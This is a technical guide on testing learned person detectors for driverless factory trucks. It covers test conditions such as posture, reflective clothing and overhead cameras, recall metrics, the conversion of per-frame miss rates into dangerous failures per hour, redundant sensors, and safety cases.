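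ASTM's *Standard Practice for Documenting Environmental Conditions* (2025) gives engineers a framework for recording the conditions in which they test automatic vehicles. According to DIN Media, the categories are lighting, emissions from other sensors, temperature, humidity, electrical interference, air quality, ground surface and boundaries. The engineer divides each category into parts, such as sunlight within ambient lighting, and notes whether conditions are steady or changing. For example, a truck driving out of a dark trailer onto a sunlit dock goes through a change in light that separate tests in the trailer and on the dock would miss.

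A useful entry includes numbers and places so that a technician can reproduce the conditions. "Normal lighting" is too vague to test, and could be replaced with "50 to 500 lux at floor level, with low sun through the east dock door on winter mornings".

ASTM's categories describe the building, but a learned detector's performance also depends on what people look like, so the list needs to include their clothing (including visitors' coats), their postures, what they carry, how fast they walk and which vehicles they work beside. Cleaners and maintenance staff are good people to ask, because they work in positions a planner might never see. If the list leaves out crouching, the site has to make sure nobody crouches near a truck, which few sites could do.

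### From conditions to test cases

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, tests cars this way. In IIHS's *Front crash prevention*, a child runs out from behind parked vehicles in daylight, and an adult crosses the road in the dark. Both tests are run with the car travelling at 12 mph and at 25 mph. Each test fixes the person, the movement, the obstruction, the light and the speed so that others can repeat it. The table gives illustrative equivalents for a factory.

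| Condition | Example test case | Effect on laser and depth sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Partial hiding | Only a worker's head and shoulders show above a pallet | No sensor on the truck detects the hidden parts |
| Posture | A mechanic kneels with their back to the truck | A flat scanner detects a kneeling body but misses a head above its plane |
| Clothing | A worker wears each issued garment in the brightest and dimmest areas | Dark fabric returns less light, and reflective strips return much more |
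| Darkness and glare | The truck drives out of a trailer towards low sun | Darkness has no effect, but strong light can interfere |
| Dust and steam | A worker walks through steam beside a washing station | Particles can block the light or cause false stops |
| Closeness to the chassis | A hand rests on the floor 20 cm from a wheel | A sensor aimed further out misses it too |
| Motion blur | The truck turns in a dim aisle as someone crosses | Little, because each light pulse is so short |
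| Camera height | A worker stands directly below a ceiling camera | Little for plain distance sensors, but learned lidar detectors can fail |
| Unfamiliar site | The detector runs on footage from this site | The same as for camera height |

Testing every combination of conditions is rarely possible. Five conditions with four settings each give 1,024 combinations, but 16 well-chosen tests are enough to pair every setting with every setting of the other conditions. Testing pairs matters because a detector can detect people in work clothing by day but fail completely to do so at night, as one car did in the road tests described below. These tests could still miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine.

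People also forget to list some conditions. An engineer can look for these by running the detector on working trucks without letting it control anything, and saving the pictures whenever the scanner stops the truck while the detector reports nobody. Most will show boxes and trolleys, but some may show people. This method can only reveal that the detector missed someone if the scanner detected them, so the engineer still has to stage tests with someone leaning in above the scan plane.

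### Hidden and crouching people

A network learns to recognise people from the parts that are visible in its training images. If a pallet hides someone's legs, many of those parts are missing, and the person's score may fall below the detection threshold. When two people overlap in the picture, the software that deletes duplicate boxes can also delete the second person's box. A detector built to ignore AGVs, like the one by Kurzidem and colleagues, needs tests with someone standing partly behind an AGV.

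The truck can also block its own sensors' view of people. *ADAPT* (2025) describes an autonomous forklift whose forks leave a shadow in its lidar data. Recognition software can't recover the missing data, so the maker has to move the sensor or add another.

The best recent measurements of how well detectors find people in unusual postures come from construction. Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula (2026), in *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation*, rendered 200 building-site scenes with the same 3D figures first standing and then kneeling, bending or in other poses taken from site images. Their detector found about 55% of the standing figures and 17 percentage points fewer of the posed ones.

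Crouching people look smaller, which might explain the difference. To check, the researchers selected 130 figures with little overlap, for which the gap was 29 points. When they shrank the standing figures to the height of the posed ones, the gap fell to 18 points, so the shape of a crouching body seems to matter too. The test counted a figure as found only if the predicted box fitted it reasonably well, so a truck might still have stopped for some of the figures counted as missed. The detector had also learned its task from only 200 construction images, which makes the gap more informative than the low overall score.

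Collecting more footage may not fix the problem. Agarwal and colleagues use software to estimate where people's joints are in site footage, then filter out uncertain estimates. By all four of their checks, kneeling and bending people passed the filter less often than everyone else, at between a quarter and two thirds of the rate, though nobody had verified the checks on the discarded examples. The researchers recommend keeping a valid box around a person for training even when the software can't work out the pose.

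### Detecting hands and feet beside the chassis

A camera pointed down the aisle may not cover the floor beside the wheels. *Near-Field Perception for Safety Enhancement of Autonomous Mobile Robots in Manufacturing Environments* (Shih, Mei and colleagues, 2026), a study by the University of Michigan and General Motors, tested three ways to cover the area within half a metre of a robot. All three used a downward-tilted camera and a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer.

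| Method | Main result | Pictures per second | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for breaks in a laser line on the floor | Found all medium and large objects | 50 | 40 ms |
| Measure how far an object shifts the line | Typical height error of 17.8 mm | 50 | 45 ms |
| Recognise objects with a learned detector | Found 82% to 92% of objects, depending on their class | 25 | 40 ms |

To test the laser line, the researchers placed tools, parts, shoes and other objects about 50 cm from the robot, each at four angles. The method missed rubber bands and thin cable ties in fewer than 5% of trials. It reacts to anything that breaks the line, so it needs no training images to detect a hand.

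The height measurements covered only seven objects. Six of the measurements were too high, including 60 mm for a 50 mm hand, and overestimates make a stop more likely. But the method can't distinguish a hand from a tool of the same height.

The learned detector is meant to solve that problem by letting the robot drive over small debris and stop for people. The published scores cover ten classes, such as bolts and Allen keys, but none for people. The paper shows a correctly detected foot in a real picture but gives no miss rate for hands or feet. It lists gloves among the small objects that the robot may drive over, so the robot could drive over a gloved hand if the detector labelled it as a glove. There is better evidence that the laser line protects people, even though it is the simplest of the three.

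A vehicle with the example truck's reaction time and brakes could stop within half a metre only if it were travelling at about 0.7 metres per second or less. Near-field sensing is therefore most useful when a truck sets off, docks or turns slowly.

### Darkness, glare and blur

In dim light, a camera records little difference between a dark jacket and the shadow behind it. Glare can turn a person in front of an open dock door into a silhouette or wash out part of the picture. A laser scanner supplies its own light, so it works in an unlit aisle where a camera does not.

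Darkness also causes blur, because a camera compensates by collecting light for longer. As an illustrative calculation, suppose a truck turns at 45 degrees per second with an exposure of 20 milliseconds. The view rotates by

45 × 0.02 = 0.9 degrees

while the camera takes one picture. A person 5 metres away and half a metre wide covers about 5.7 degrees, so the blur smears them by about a sixth of their width. An arm or a lower leg, at about 1.4 degrees, could largely disappear. With a 2-millisecond exposure, the smear would be a tenth as large. Tests with a parked truck would miss this failure, and so would tests with a moving truck in bright light.

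### Reflective work clothing

Many factories require high-visibility clothing, and *From Safety Standards to Safe Operation with Mobile Robotic Systems Deployment* lists it among the measures that protect people from mobile robots. The clothing helps drivers notice pedestrians, but two sets of road tests suggest that it can make automatic braking systems less likely to detect them.

IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) reports night tests of three 2023 cars. A dummy crossed the road as each car approached at 25 mph. When the dummy wore black clothes with reflective strips on its limbs and joints, the Honda CR-V and Mazda CX-5 did not slow under any road lighting. When it wore plain black under the brightest lighting (20 lux), they slowed by an average of 39% and 84%, respectively. The Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in all but one of its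 runs. The underlying paper, Kidd and Spivey's *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (2025), suggests that the systems may have treated the strips as separate pieces instead of one human form. Kidd and Spivey did not test that explanation. Real roadworkers' strips are also usually on fluorescent fabric, whereas the dummy's were on black.

The American motoring association AAA used real workwear, a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective strips. In AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), the clothing did no harm by day in any of four cars. At night, without street lighting, the results differed:

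| Car | Collisions avoided in standard clothing | Collisions avoided in high-visibility clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Toyota Camry | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The Accord responded in three of its five runs with standard clothing and in none with workwear. If clothing made no difference, all three responses would still fall in the standard-clothing runs about one time in twelve. The Accord result is more convincing alongside IIHS's, because the CR-V, also a Honda, never slowed for a reflective jacket.

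The collision rates don't transfer to factories, where trucks are slower and use different detectors, but the strips behave the same way there. They send light back towards its source, so in an unlit aisle or on a loading dock at night, a camera close to a truck's lamps may record bright stripes on an almost invisible body. In a well-lit hall the strips stand out much less, and AAA's daytime results are the better guide.

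If everyone on a site has to wear the same jacket, a detector that fails to recognize people in that jacket could miss the whole workforce. The maker should therefore test every garment the site issues, in the dimmest area where trucks run and with the truck's own lamps on. The reflective strips on these garments can also help a laser sensor detect people. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) includes a method for locating people in orchards by the strong lidar reflections from their high-visibility clothing.

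### High cameras and unfamiliar sites

From above, a person is mostly head and shoulders, with foreshortened legs. Detectors trained on eye-level photographs have few examples of that shape. Taiwo and Ekechi (2026), in *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking*, ran a widely used detector, without retraining it, on public videos of pedestrians filmed from above. It found 43% of the people in one scene, 26% in another, and 9% in a third, which was filmed from almost directly overhead and supplied only six frames. People also looked small in these videos, and at its default picture size the detector found hardly anyone. The scenes were outdoors, and a detector trained on overhead views should do better, but the results are a warning for any site planning to connect a standard detector to ceiling cameras.

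Learned detectors can also miss people in laser data. In *Person Detection and Tracking from an Overhead Crane LiDAR*, Jayawickrama, Toikka and Ojala (2026) mounted a lidar on a crane 2.9 metres above an indoor work area and tested detectors trained on data from road vehicles. Two found nobody. Two others, SECOND and VoxelNeXt, found 52% and 43% of the people within 5 metres.

The researchers then retrained the detectors on 29 scans from the site, in which they had labelled the people by hand. In tests with ten people who were not in those scans, SECOND now found 85% and VoxelNeXt 73%. Collecting and labelling local data for a day or two may therefore help more than switching to a better model, though SECOND still missed about one person in seven.

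### Measures that reveal dangerous misses

Developers usually report a detector's average precision, which summarises the trade-off between precision and recall over all confidence thresholds, although a truck uses only one threshold. Precision is the share of the detector's reports that are correct, and recall is the share of people present that it finds.

Suppose a detector scores 90 of 100 people above 0.5 and the other ten at about 0.2, while every false detection scores below 0.1. Its average precision is 100%, because every person scores higher than every false detection. A truck with its threshold set at 0.5 would still miss ten people. The learned detector that Shih and colleagues tested has a similar gap between its mean average precision of 100% and its recall, which was as low as 82%.

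Recall at the chosen threshold is a better measure, but overall recall can be high even when the detector misses many people in a rare condition. If 2% of people are crouching and the detector finds 98% of the others but only half of the crouching ones, its overall recall is still 97%. Developers should report recall separately for each posture, garment and light level, along with the number of examples of each.

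They should also report it by distance, in separate bands. After retraining, VoxelNeXt found 87% of the people within 3 metres of the lidar and 74% of those within 4 metres. Since the second figure includes everyone in the first, its recall between 3 and 4 metres must have been below 74%. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) proposes a safety-weighted recall, which gives dangerous objects more weight. For example, if a detector finds three distant people with a weight of 0.1 each but misses a nearby one with a weight of 1, its ordinary recall is 75% and its weighted recall is

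0.3 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 23%.

The choice of weights affects the result, so a maker should publish them with the score.

A truck has many chances to detect someone as it approaches, so it is more useful to measure misses per encounter than per image. Those chances are unlikely to be independent, because the person usually wears the same clothes and is often in the same posture from frame to frame. *How Does Perception Affect Safety* (2023) assumes that they are independent, in which case a detector with 90% recall would miss someone in ten consecutive frames only once in ten billion times. In AAA's night tests, however, the Accord gave no warning at any point in five whole approaches to the dummy in workwear.

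Taiwo and Ekechi placed simulated robots in their videos and counted the encounters with people. In one scene, with a stop rule based on straight-line distance, the system failed to stop in 57% of the moments when someone was within half a metre of a robot. It missed 45% of the encounters completely. Of the 57 percentage points, 33 came from people for whom the system had no position and 24 from people it had put in the wrong place. Better camera calibration could help correct the wrong positions, but not find the people the detector missed.

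A late detection can be as bad as none. *Toolbox Spotter* (2021), which describes a camera system for heavy industry, measures both the share of people who trigger an alert and the time from their first appearance to that alert. In AAA's tests, the Accord first warned of the dummy in standard clothing at 17 to 18 metres by day. At night it first warned at 7 to 11 metres, when it warned at all. A truck moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 0.75 metres during a half-second delay, which is more than a third of a 2.0-metre protective field. Testers should start timing when the person first becomes visible to the camera, so that time spent hidden behind a rack doesn't count against the detector.

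Some researchers combine these measures into one score. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) includes detection time in its score and sorts the results into five grades from insufficient to excellent. Two of the systems it compares have similar precision (0.43 and 0.50) but very different safety scores (0.19 and 0.47). Even with a combined score, someone deciding whether a truck can run past a repair bay still needs the separate figure for kneeling people.

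### What synthetic images can show

Synthetic images let an engineer repeat a scene with a single change, and stage dangerous situations without putting anyone near a moving truck. Agarwal and colleagues could separate the effect of posture from that of size only because they controlled both. A second detector of a different design also found fewer of the posed figures, with a detection rate about 15 percentage points lower, so the effect is less likely to be peculiar to one model.

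The absolute miss rate is much less trustworthy. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced their original 3D figures with new ones, all standing, recall rose by 17 points, so changing the artwork mattered as much as changing the posture. A detector that finds 95% of rendered workers could do far better or worse with real ones.

Shih and colleagues made their images by pasting cut-out photographs of 70 items onto pictures of factory floors. They divided the finished scenes into training and test sets, so the same photograph of a wrench could appear in both. A detector may score high on such a test partly because it was trained on the same photographs. Pasted objects may also lack the shadows and obstructions that make real ones hard to detect.

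An engineer can check a simulator by rebuilding some of the real test cases in it. If the detector does worst in the same conditions in the simulator as in the real tests, the simulator is a reasonable guide to which real tests to run next. It still contains only the conditions somebody thought to model, so footage from the site is more likely to reveal unexpected ones.

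## Converting missed detections into dangerous failures per hour

Developers measure how often a learned detector misses a person in an image, but machinery standards limit a safety function's rate of dangerous failures per hour. To convert one into the other, an engineer needs to know how often people get in the machine's way and how likely the detector is to keep missing someone until it is too late to stop. Kurzidem and colleagues at Fraunhofer IKS attempted this conversion for a factory.

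### The Fraunhofer IKS study

The researchers placed a robot arm in the middle of a laboratory that represented a production hall, and people worked beside it. Three ceiling cameras recorded colour and depth from different angles, so that a person hidden from one camera might still be visible to the other two.

The safety function stops only the arm, not the AGVs that pass it. Kurzidem and colleagues assume that the AGVs have their own non-AI protection, which the study does not cover. Their figures therefore apply to a fixed machine, and a truck that relied on the same detector would need a higher performance level.

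They followed the development cycle in ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, and looked for scenes that are difficult for ordinary detectors. They labelled 7,532 people in a test set of 2,520 frames (single pictures). The detector missed 1,897 of them, or about 25%.

Because the scenes were deliberately hard, the detector would probably miss fewer people in ordinary work. The 25% is also a rate per person, while the arm needs to stop if the detector finds anyone. The frames contained three people on average, so the detector could miss one and still stop the arm for another. That may not protect people near a truck, because the detector may find someone well clear of the truck's path and miss someone in it.

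The dangerous misses fell into three groups:

- Hidden people, such as someone carrying a box that covers most of their body.
- Unusual postures, such as someone bending down to tie a shoe.
- Unexpected appearance, such as someone in a fire protection suit.

The researchers chose the three camera angles to detect hidden people. They chose a motion detector, a conventional program that involves no learning, to detect people in unusual postures, and also intended it as a general fallback when the learned detector fails. They suggest more varied training images to address unexpected appearance.

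A motion detector could find a crouching mechanic whom the network doesn't recognise, if the mechanic is moving. Both programs could miss someone who has collapsed or is holding still to read a gauge. AGVs move too, so an arm that stopped for all movement would lose the advantage of telling people from vehicles. Kurzidem and colleagues give no test results for the motion detector, so nobody can yet say how many of the 1,897 misses it would have caught.

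### Combining nine frames

The target for the learned detector was performance level b, which allows fewer than 1 dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. A detector that misses a quarter of the people in its test pictures is nowhere near that, so the researchers considered combining consecutive frames. If the chance of missing someone in one frame is 0.2518, and a miss in one frame makes a miss in the next no more likely, the chance of missing them in all of n frames is

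0.2518ⁿ.

This is about 1.6 in 100,000 for eight frames and 0.4 in 100,000 for nine. The target is 1 in 100,000, so Kurzidem and colleagues conclude that nine frames would meet it if the frames are independent.

The formula describes a system that stops the arm if it detects a person in any one of the nine frames. A single false detection would also stop the arm. For example, a camera that takes ten pictures a second and falsely reports a person in 1% of them would produce 360 false reports an hour. Requiring the system to detect a person in at least five of the nine frames would filter out most of these false reports. But the chance of missing a real person would then be about 5%, even if the frames were independent.

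Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works through this trade-off for an aircraft system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a no-entry sign. The system gives a warning only if it detects the sign in at least 6 of 12 images. Pai starts from the acceptable risk of a missing warning and calculates that the detector may miss the sign in at most about 12% of images. With the 25% miss rate from the Fraunhofer test, the same rule would fail to confirm about 1.5% of signs.

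### From encounters to hours

The nine-frame result is the probability of missing a person during one encounter, so an engineer can't substitute it for the target measure, which is failures per hour. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, list the limits that IEC sets for each kind of measure. At safety integrity level 1, a part that is rarely needed may fail once in 10 uses, while a part in continuous operation may fail only once in 100,000 hours.

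The conversion needs the encounter rate:

dangerous failures per hour = encounters per hour × chance of missing the person × chance that the miss is dangerous.

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) uses a product of this kind for a self-driving car approaching a stopped car. It sets the last factor to 1, which assumes that every sufficiently long run of misses ends in a crash. That is also a sensible starting point for a truck, until there is evidence that people usually step aside.

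Suppose, for illustration, that people come into the machine's way 60 times an hour. With nine independent frames, the rate is

60 × 0.0000041 ≈ 2.4 in 10,000 per hour,

about 24 times the limit for level b. Comparing the nine-frame probability directly with the hourly limit, as Kurzidem and colleagues do, is correct only if there is one encounter an hour.

More frames would easily correct this error if each frame were an independent chance to detect the person. At 60 encounters an hour, twelve frames would meet level b, and thirteen would just meet level d, the minimum for personnel detection on a driverless truck. These results depend on the assumption of independence, and a detector that fails on a quarter of difficult pictures does not become as dependable as a certified scanner by taking pictures for 1.3 seconds.

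### When the detector misses the same person every time

Kurzidem and colleagues state this condition and equate it with the absence of systematic errors and functional insufficiencies. Their tests found three groups of functional insufficiencies, so the condition does not hold for people like the one tying a shoe.

Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, explain that whether a detector finds an object depends mainly on features of the object and its surroundings, which change little from one moment to the next. In their example, a lidar detector lost a car for three time steps and then found it again. A tracking program that treated the three misses as independent would have calculated an 11% chance that the car was still there. Allowing for objects that are temporarily undetectable raised the figure to 87.5%. On a truck, the first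 program could discard a person it had already detected, even though that person was still in the aisle.

As an illustrative calculation, suppose that 1% of encounters involve a posture that the detector misses in 95% of frames. The chance of missing that person in all nine frames is

0.95⁹ ≈ 63%,

so the detector misses about 0.6% of all encounters from start to finish. That is about 1,500 times the figure for independent frames. The average miss rate per frame could still be 25%, so a developer who measured only the average could not tell the two situations apart.

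The table compares these cases at 60 encounters an hour. The limit for level b is 0.00001 dangerous failures per hour.

| Illustrative case | Share of encounters missed | Missed encounters per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One frame | 25% | 15 |
| Nine independent frames | 4 in a million | 0.00024 |
| Twelve independent frames | 7 in 100 million | 0.000004 |
| Nine frames, with 1% of encounters in the difficult posture | 0.6% | 0.38 |

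In the last case, the detector misses someone about once every two and a half hours. Doubling the number of frames to 18 would only reduce the share of missed encounters to 0.4%. To meet level b, the system would need about 215 frames, or more than 21 seconds of images. Training the detector to recognise the posture would help far more than adding frames.

Two calculations for cars show how much assuming independence can lower an estimated failure rate. Salay and colleagues tested a lidar detector that missed the car ahead in about 5% of frames. They estimated that a crash required at least 14 misses, because the tracker drops an object only after nine misses in a row, and the car then has to go without braking for five more frames. They treated the misses as independent and calculated a failure chance of about 1 in 10,000 per encounter. At 40 km/h, with a stopped car every 500 metres, there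 are 80 encounters an hour, which gives 0.008 failures an hour.

Salvi, Weiss and Trapp (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, used the same encounter rate for a camera detector but counted every missed frame as a crash. With a miss rate of 23%, this gives about 18 crashes an hour. That figure is far too pessimistic, since a single missed frame rarely matters, but it doesn't assume that misses are independent. The two calculations also use different detectors, so the independence assumption doesn't explain the whole gap between their results. The true rate for either car lies somewhere in a very wide range and depends mostly on how long misses last, which was not measured for either one.

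Salay and colleagues acknowledge that it is unrealistic to treat misses of unusual cars as independent, because a detector that misses such a car once will probably miss it every time. Their results also show that a rare condition can dominate the estimate when it has had little testing. Their detector missed slightly fewer cars in crowded scenes than in ordinary ones, but they had only 67 crowded frames, so the upper limit for the miss rate was 11%, compared with 6.7% in ordinary scenes. After they combined the frames, the estimated chance of a dangerous run of misses was about 180 times as high in crowded scenes.

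A developer can measure the dependence between misses directly by staging whole encounters and recording the longest run of misses in each. If misses were independent and occurred in 25% of frames, a run of nine would almost never occur in a few hundred encounters, so even one would strongly suggest that the nine-frame calculation doesn't apply.

### The distance a truck travels while it waits

At ten frames a second, nine frames take 0.9 seconds. A truck moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 1.35 metres in that time. If this delay is added to the example truck's usual reaction time, its stopping distance grows from 1.6 metres to about 2.9 metres, not counting the allowances for measurement error or feet.

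The detector will find most people in the first frame or two, so the usual delay is much shorter. But the low miss probability depends on the system having all nine frames, so the truck must still be able to stop if it detects the person only in the last one. The delay also matters for the robot arm. The Fraunhofer study's operating conditions allow for people walking at 1.6 metres per second, and at that speed someone gets about 1.4 metres closer to the arm during nine frames.

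A faster camera shortens the delay to 0.3 seconds for nine frames at 30 frames a second, but the frames are also more alike. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) assumes that frames from a self-driving car are probably strongly related if the car has moved less than a metre between them, and mostly unrelated after ten metres. The truck moves 15 cm between frames at ten frames a second and 5 cm at thirty. By this rough rule, which the paper did not test, nine frames give a truck little more than one independent chance to detect someone.

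Some evidence suggests that extra frames help less in practice than independent frames would. *TRIM* (2026) describes a program that monitors a 3D object detector for signs of failure. When the researchers set it to catch 95% of failures, using eight frames instead of one reduced its false alarm rate from 83% to 77%. The figures don't carry over to a truck, because the program looks for a detector's mistakes rather than for people.

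### How many hours a test would take

A maker could avoid these assumptions by running the complete system and counting dangerous misses. The formula for a fleet's severe injuries applies here too. For 95% confidence that the rate is below r per hour, the number of failure-free hours is

T = −ln(0.05) ÷ r ≈ 3 ÷ r.

Showing that the rate of dangerous failures is below 1 in a million per hour, the limit for level d, would take about 3 million test hours without a dangerous miss. A fleet of 100 trucks that each run 6,000 hours a year would need five years. One dangerous miss during the test would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours, or nearly eight years. Level b would take 300,000 hours without a dangerous miss, or six months for the same fleet.

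The same calculation applies to self-driving cars. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) gives an example in which a car would need 844 million failure-free miles, including a safety factor of two. Short trials prove little. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) uses an example of 2,000 hours of lane-keeping without a failure. Its method adds one to the number of failures and divides by the hours, which gives an estimate of 1 failure in 2,000 hours, 500 times the limit for level d.

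The calculation also assumes a constant failure rate. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) warns that software updates and changes in the environment can break this assumption. For a truck, meeting this assumption would mean five years without retraining the detector and without any new workwear or rearranged racks that affect it, so a maker that retrains its detector every few months could never finish the test.

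Missed detections trigger no alarm, so somebody also has to find them. At 60 encounters an hour, 3 million hours contain 180 million encounters. Gottschalk and colleagues put the cost of labelling one road picture by hand at €0.78 or more. At that rate, labelling one picture from each encounter would cost at least €140 million. Comparing the detector with the truck's laser scanner is much cheaper, but it can't reveal people whom both missed.

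Testing on single images takes far less work. Pai calculates that about 26,000 independent images are enough to measure a miss rate to within 1.2 percentage points, with a 0.1% chance of a larger error. This gives a miss rate per image, and the developer needs to know how the misses cluster before converting it to dangerous failures per hour. Pai assumes that images are independent when setting the requirement for the detector, but says that developers must not rely on that assumption when they verify it, because consecutive images are related.

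The test images also have to represent the work the truck will do. Goldman and Tsotsos argue that developers usually choose test images by category or convenience, so the usual error margins don't apply, and that collecting more images in the same way won't help. They make an exception when someone can collect everything a process produces, such as all the X-rays taken at one hospital in a year. A factory is closer to this exception than a public road is. A site could record every encounter for several weeks and label a random sample, though the result would apply only to that site while the work stayed much the same.

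### Testing one condition at a time

*CUBICS* (2026) also calls test mileage impractical for rare catastrophic failures and instead estimates a failure probability for each situation. The engineer multiplies the encounter rate in each condition by the chance of missing a person in that condition and adds the results. In the illustrative case with the difficult posture, almost the entire failure rate comes from 0.6 encounters an hour, so the engineer knows to focus the next tests on those encounters.

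Collecting the required evidence would still take a lot of testing. If people kneel in front of the truck 0.6 times an hour, and the whole allowance for level d is assigned to this condition, the detector may miss them in only about 1 in 600,000 encounters. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 1.8 million staged encounters without a miss.

Suppose the site instead changes how maintenance staff work, so that someone kneels in a truck's path only once in 6,000 hours. The detector could then miss about 1 in 170 of these encounters, and about 500 successful tests would be enough. Cutting the number of encounters by some factor lowers the rate of dangerous failures as much as improving the detector by that factor, and it can be much easier to demonstrate. The allowance also has to cover every other condition, so the real requirement would be somewhat stricter. The site would need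 to keep counting the encounters, because the argument fails if kneeling near trucks becomes common again.

### What a second sensor adds

A second sensor that fails for different reasons can reduce both the failure rate and the amount of testing needed. If two detectors each miss 1 person in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both miss the same person once in a million encounters. Using the formula from Gottschalk and colleagues, a developer could support the one-in-a-million figure with about 3,700 failure-free encounters for each detector, instead of 3 million for the pair.

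The gain shrinks quickly if the two tend to miss the same people. For two detectors with the same miss probability p and a correlation ρ between their misses, the chance that both miss is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p).

A correlation of 0 means the misses are independent, and 1 means the detectors always miss the same people. The table gives illustrative results for p = 1 in 1,000.

| Correlation between misses | Chance that both miss |
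|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in a million |
| 0.01 | 11 in a million |
| 0.6 | 600 in a million |

If the two detectors' misses have a correlation of even 0.01, the pair fails to detect 11 times as often as it would if the misses were independent. At a correlation of 0.6, adding the second detector removes only 40% of the misses.

Gottschalk and colleagues measured correlations close to 0.6 between neural networks, even when the networks had different designs, starting values and training data. They could train the networks to make unrelated mistakes, but this made each network less accurate. Giving the networks different views of the same 3D object reduced the correlation more effectively, though still not enough to match independent detectors. These experiments used simple tasks, such as recognising handwritten characters, so the correlation for two person detectors could be higher or lower. The results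 are still a good reason not to count a second network as an independent safeguard without measuring how often both fail together.

Unlike the learned detector, the motion detector in the Fraunhofer study doesn't need to recognise a posture or a uniform, but it uses the same cameras. A box that hides someone from the cameras hides them from both detectors, and a frozen picture would stop both from working. A truck's laser scanner complements the camera better, except where someone leans in above the scan plane. An engineer therefore has to work out the benefit of adding a second detector separately for each condition, rather than multiply two overall miss rates.

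Even different types of sensor can fail from a shared cause. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes software faults that delay or freeze data before the system combines it, and calibration faults that shift positions while each sensor still appears to work normally. On a truck, a bent bracket holding both the camera and the scanner could also shift positions this way. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) distinguishes between sensors that feed one shared picture of the surroundings and separate channels that can each operate the vehicle alone. Sensors that feed a shared picture are not independent, even if they cover the same area.

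Engineers have models for failures with a shared cause, but *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* notes that the models' parameters are hard to estimate from rare events. To measure how often two good sensors miss the same person, a tester has to wait for joint misses, which can take as long as testing the whole system. It is more practical to provoke the shared causes. A tester can fill the aisle with steam, delay the data, knock the bracket out of line or have someone lean in from behind a rack, and check each time whether at least one channel still stops the truck. These tests can show that two sensors are not independent before anyone multiplies their miss rates, but they won't produce a failure rate.

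## Building and judging the safety case for a learned detector

To show by testing alone that a learned detector meets performance level d, a maker would need about 3 million hours without a dangerous miss. A maker that can't wait that long has to combine several weaker kinds of evidence and explain why they are enough together. It does this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The safety case starts with one claim about the whole system and splits it into smaller claims until a test result, calculation or record can support each one.

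### An example case for a detector that slows a truck

In the illustrative case below, a truck travels at up to 1.5 metres per second. Its certified scanner has a 2.0-metre protective field and can't stop the truck in time for someone walking towards it. The maker therefore adds a learned detector that slows the truck to 0.5 metres per second, which is slow enough for it to stop in time.

The top claim is that in at least 99% of encounters where a person walks towards the truck, it has slowed to 0.5 metres per second by the time the person is 2 metres away.

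This claim applies to one named hall with a dry, level floor and lighting of 100 to 500 lux. It covers adults in the site's workwear who walk upright at up to 1.6 metres per second and are in clear view from at least 7 metres. The detector must recognise them by the time they are 5.5 metres away. If it needs half a second of images to do so, the gap between person and truck shrinks by about 1.6 metres in that time. The claim does not cover blind corners, so the truck needs a lower speed limit there.

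| Part of the case | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Recognising a walker at 5.5 metres leaves enough time to slow down | Braking tests with a full load, and the stopping calculation |
| Data | The images cover every stated condition | Counts of people by garment, carried load and light level, and a second person's check of the labels |
| Model | The maker chose the network and threshold by a rule set in advance | A development log, with results for the rejected versions |
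| Testing | The detector recognises at least 99% of walkers in time in each condition | 300 staged encounters per condition without a failure, run by a separate team |
| Integration | The detector is fast enough on the truck and cannot alter the scanner's field | Timing measurements, and tests with a frozen picture and an unplugged camera |

If the detector doesn't fail in 300 test encounters, the maker can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1%, as long as the encounters are independent and typical. Showing this separately for each of six conditions would take 1,800 encounters, or 60 hours at two minutes each.

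The target can be this modest because the scanner still stops the truck. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, note that a conventional backup may reduce what the developer has to prove about the learned component. If the detector replaced the scanner and met people 60 times an hour, it would have to miss fewer than one person in 60 million to meet level d.

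The weakest link in the example is the step from staged encounters to real ones. Testers know that a truck is coming, and they walk as the test plan tells them to. Suppose 5% of real walkers push a tall trolley, nobody thought to test trolleys, and the detector misses half of these people. Even if it misses only 1% of everyone else, the overall failure rate is

0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.01 ≈ 3.5%,

although the truck passed every test.

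The scanner can help the maker find such gaps. Whenever a person enters the protective field while the truck is moving faster than 0.5 metres per second, either the early slowing failed or the person appeared too late for it to work. Someone has to look through the saved pictures to separate these two cases and discard events triggered by boxes. This review gives the maker a failure rate from real work, which 300 more staged encounters would not.

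### What AMLAS requires

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, has six stages: defining the scope, setting requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. At each stage the developer fills in a template for part of the argument and attaches the evidence. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which presents a safety case for a learned component in a pedestrian emergency braking system, counts 34 items of evidence in the full AMLAS process.

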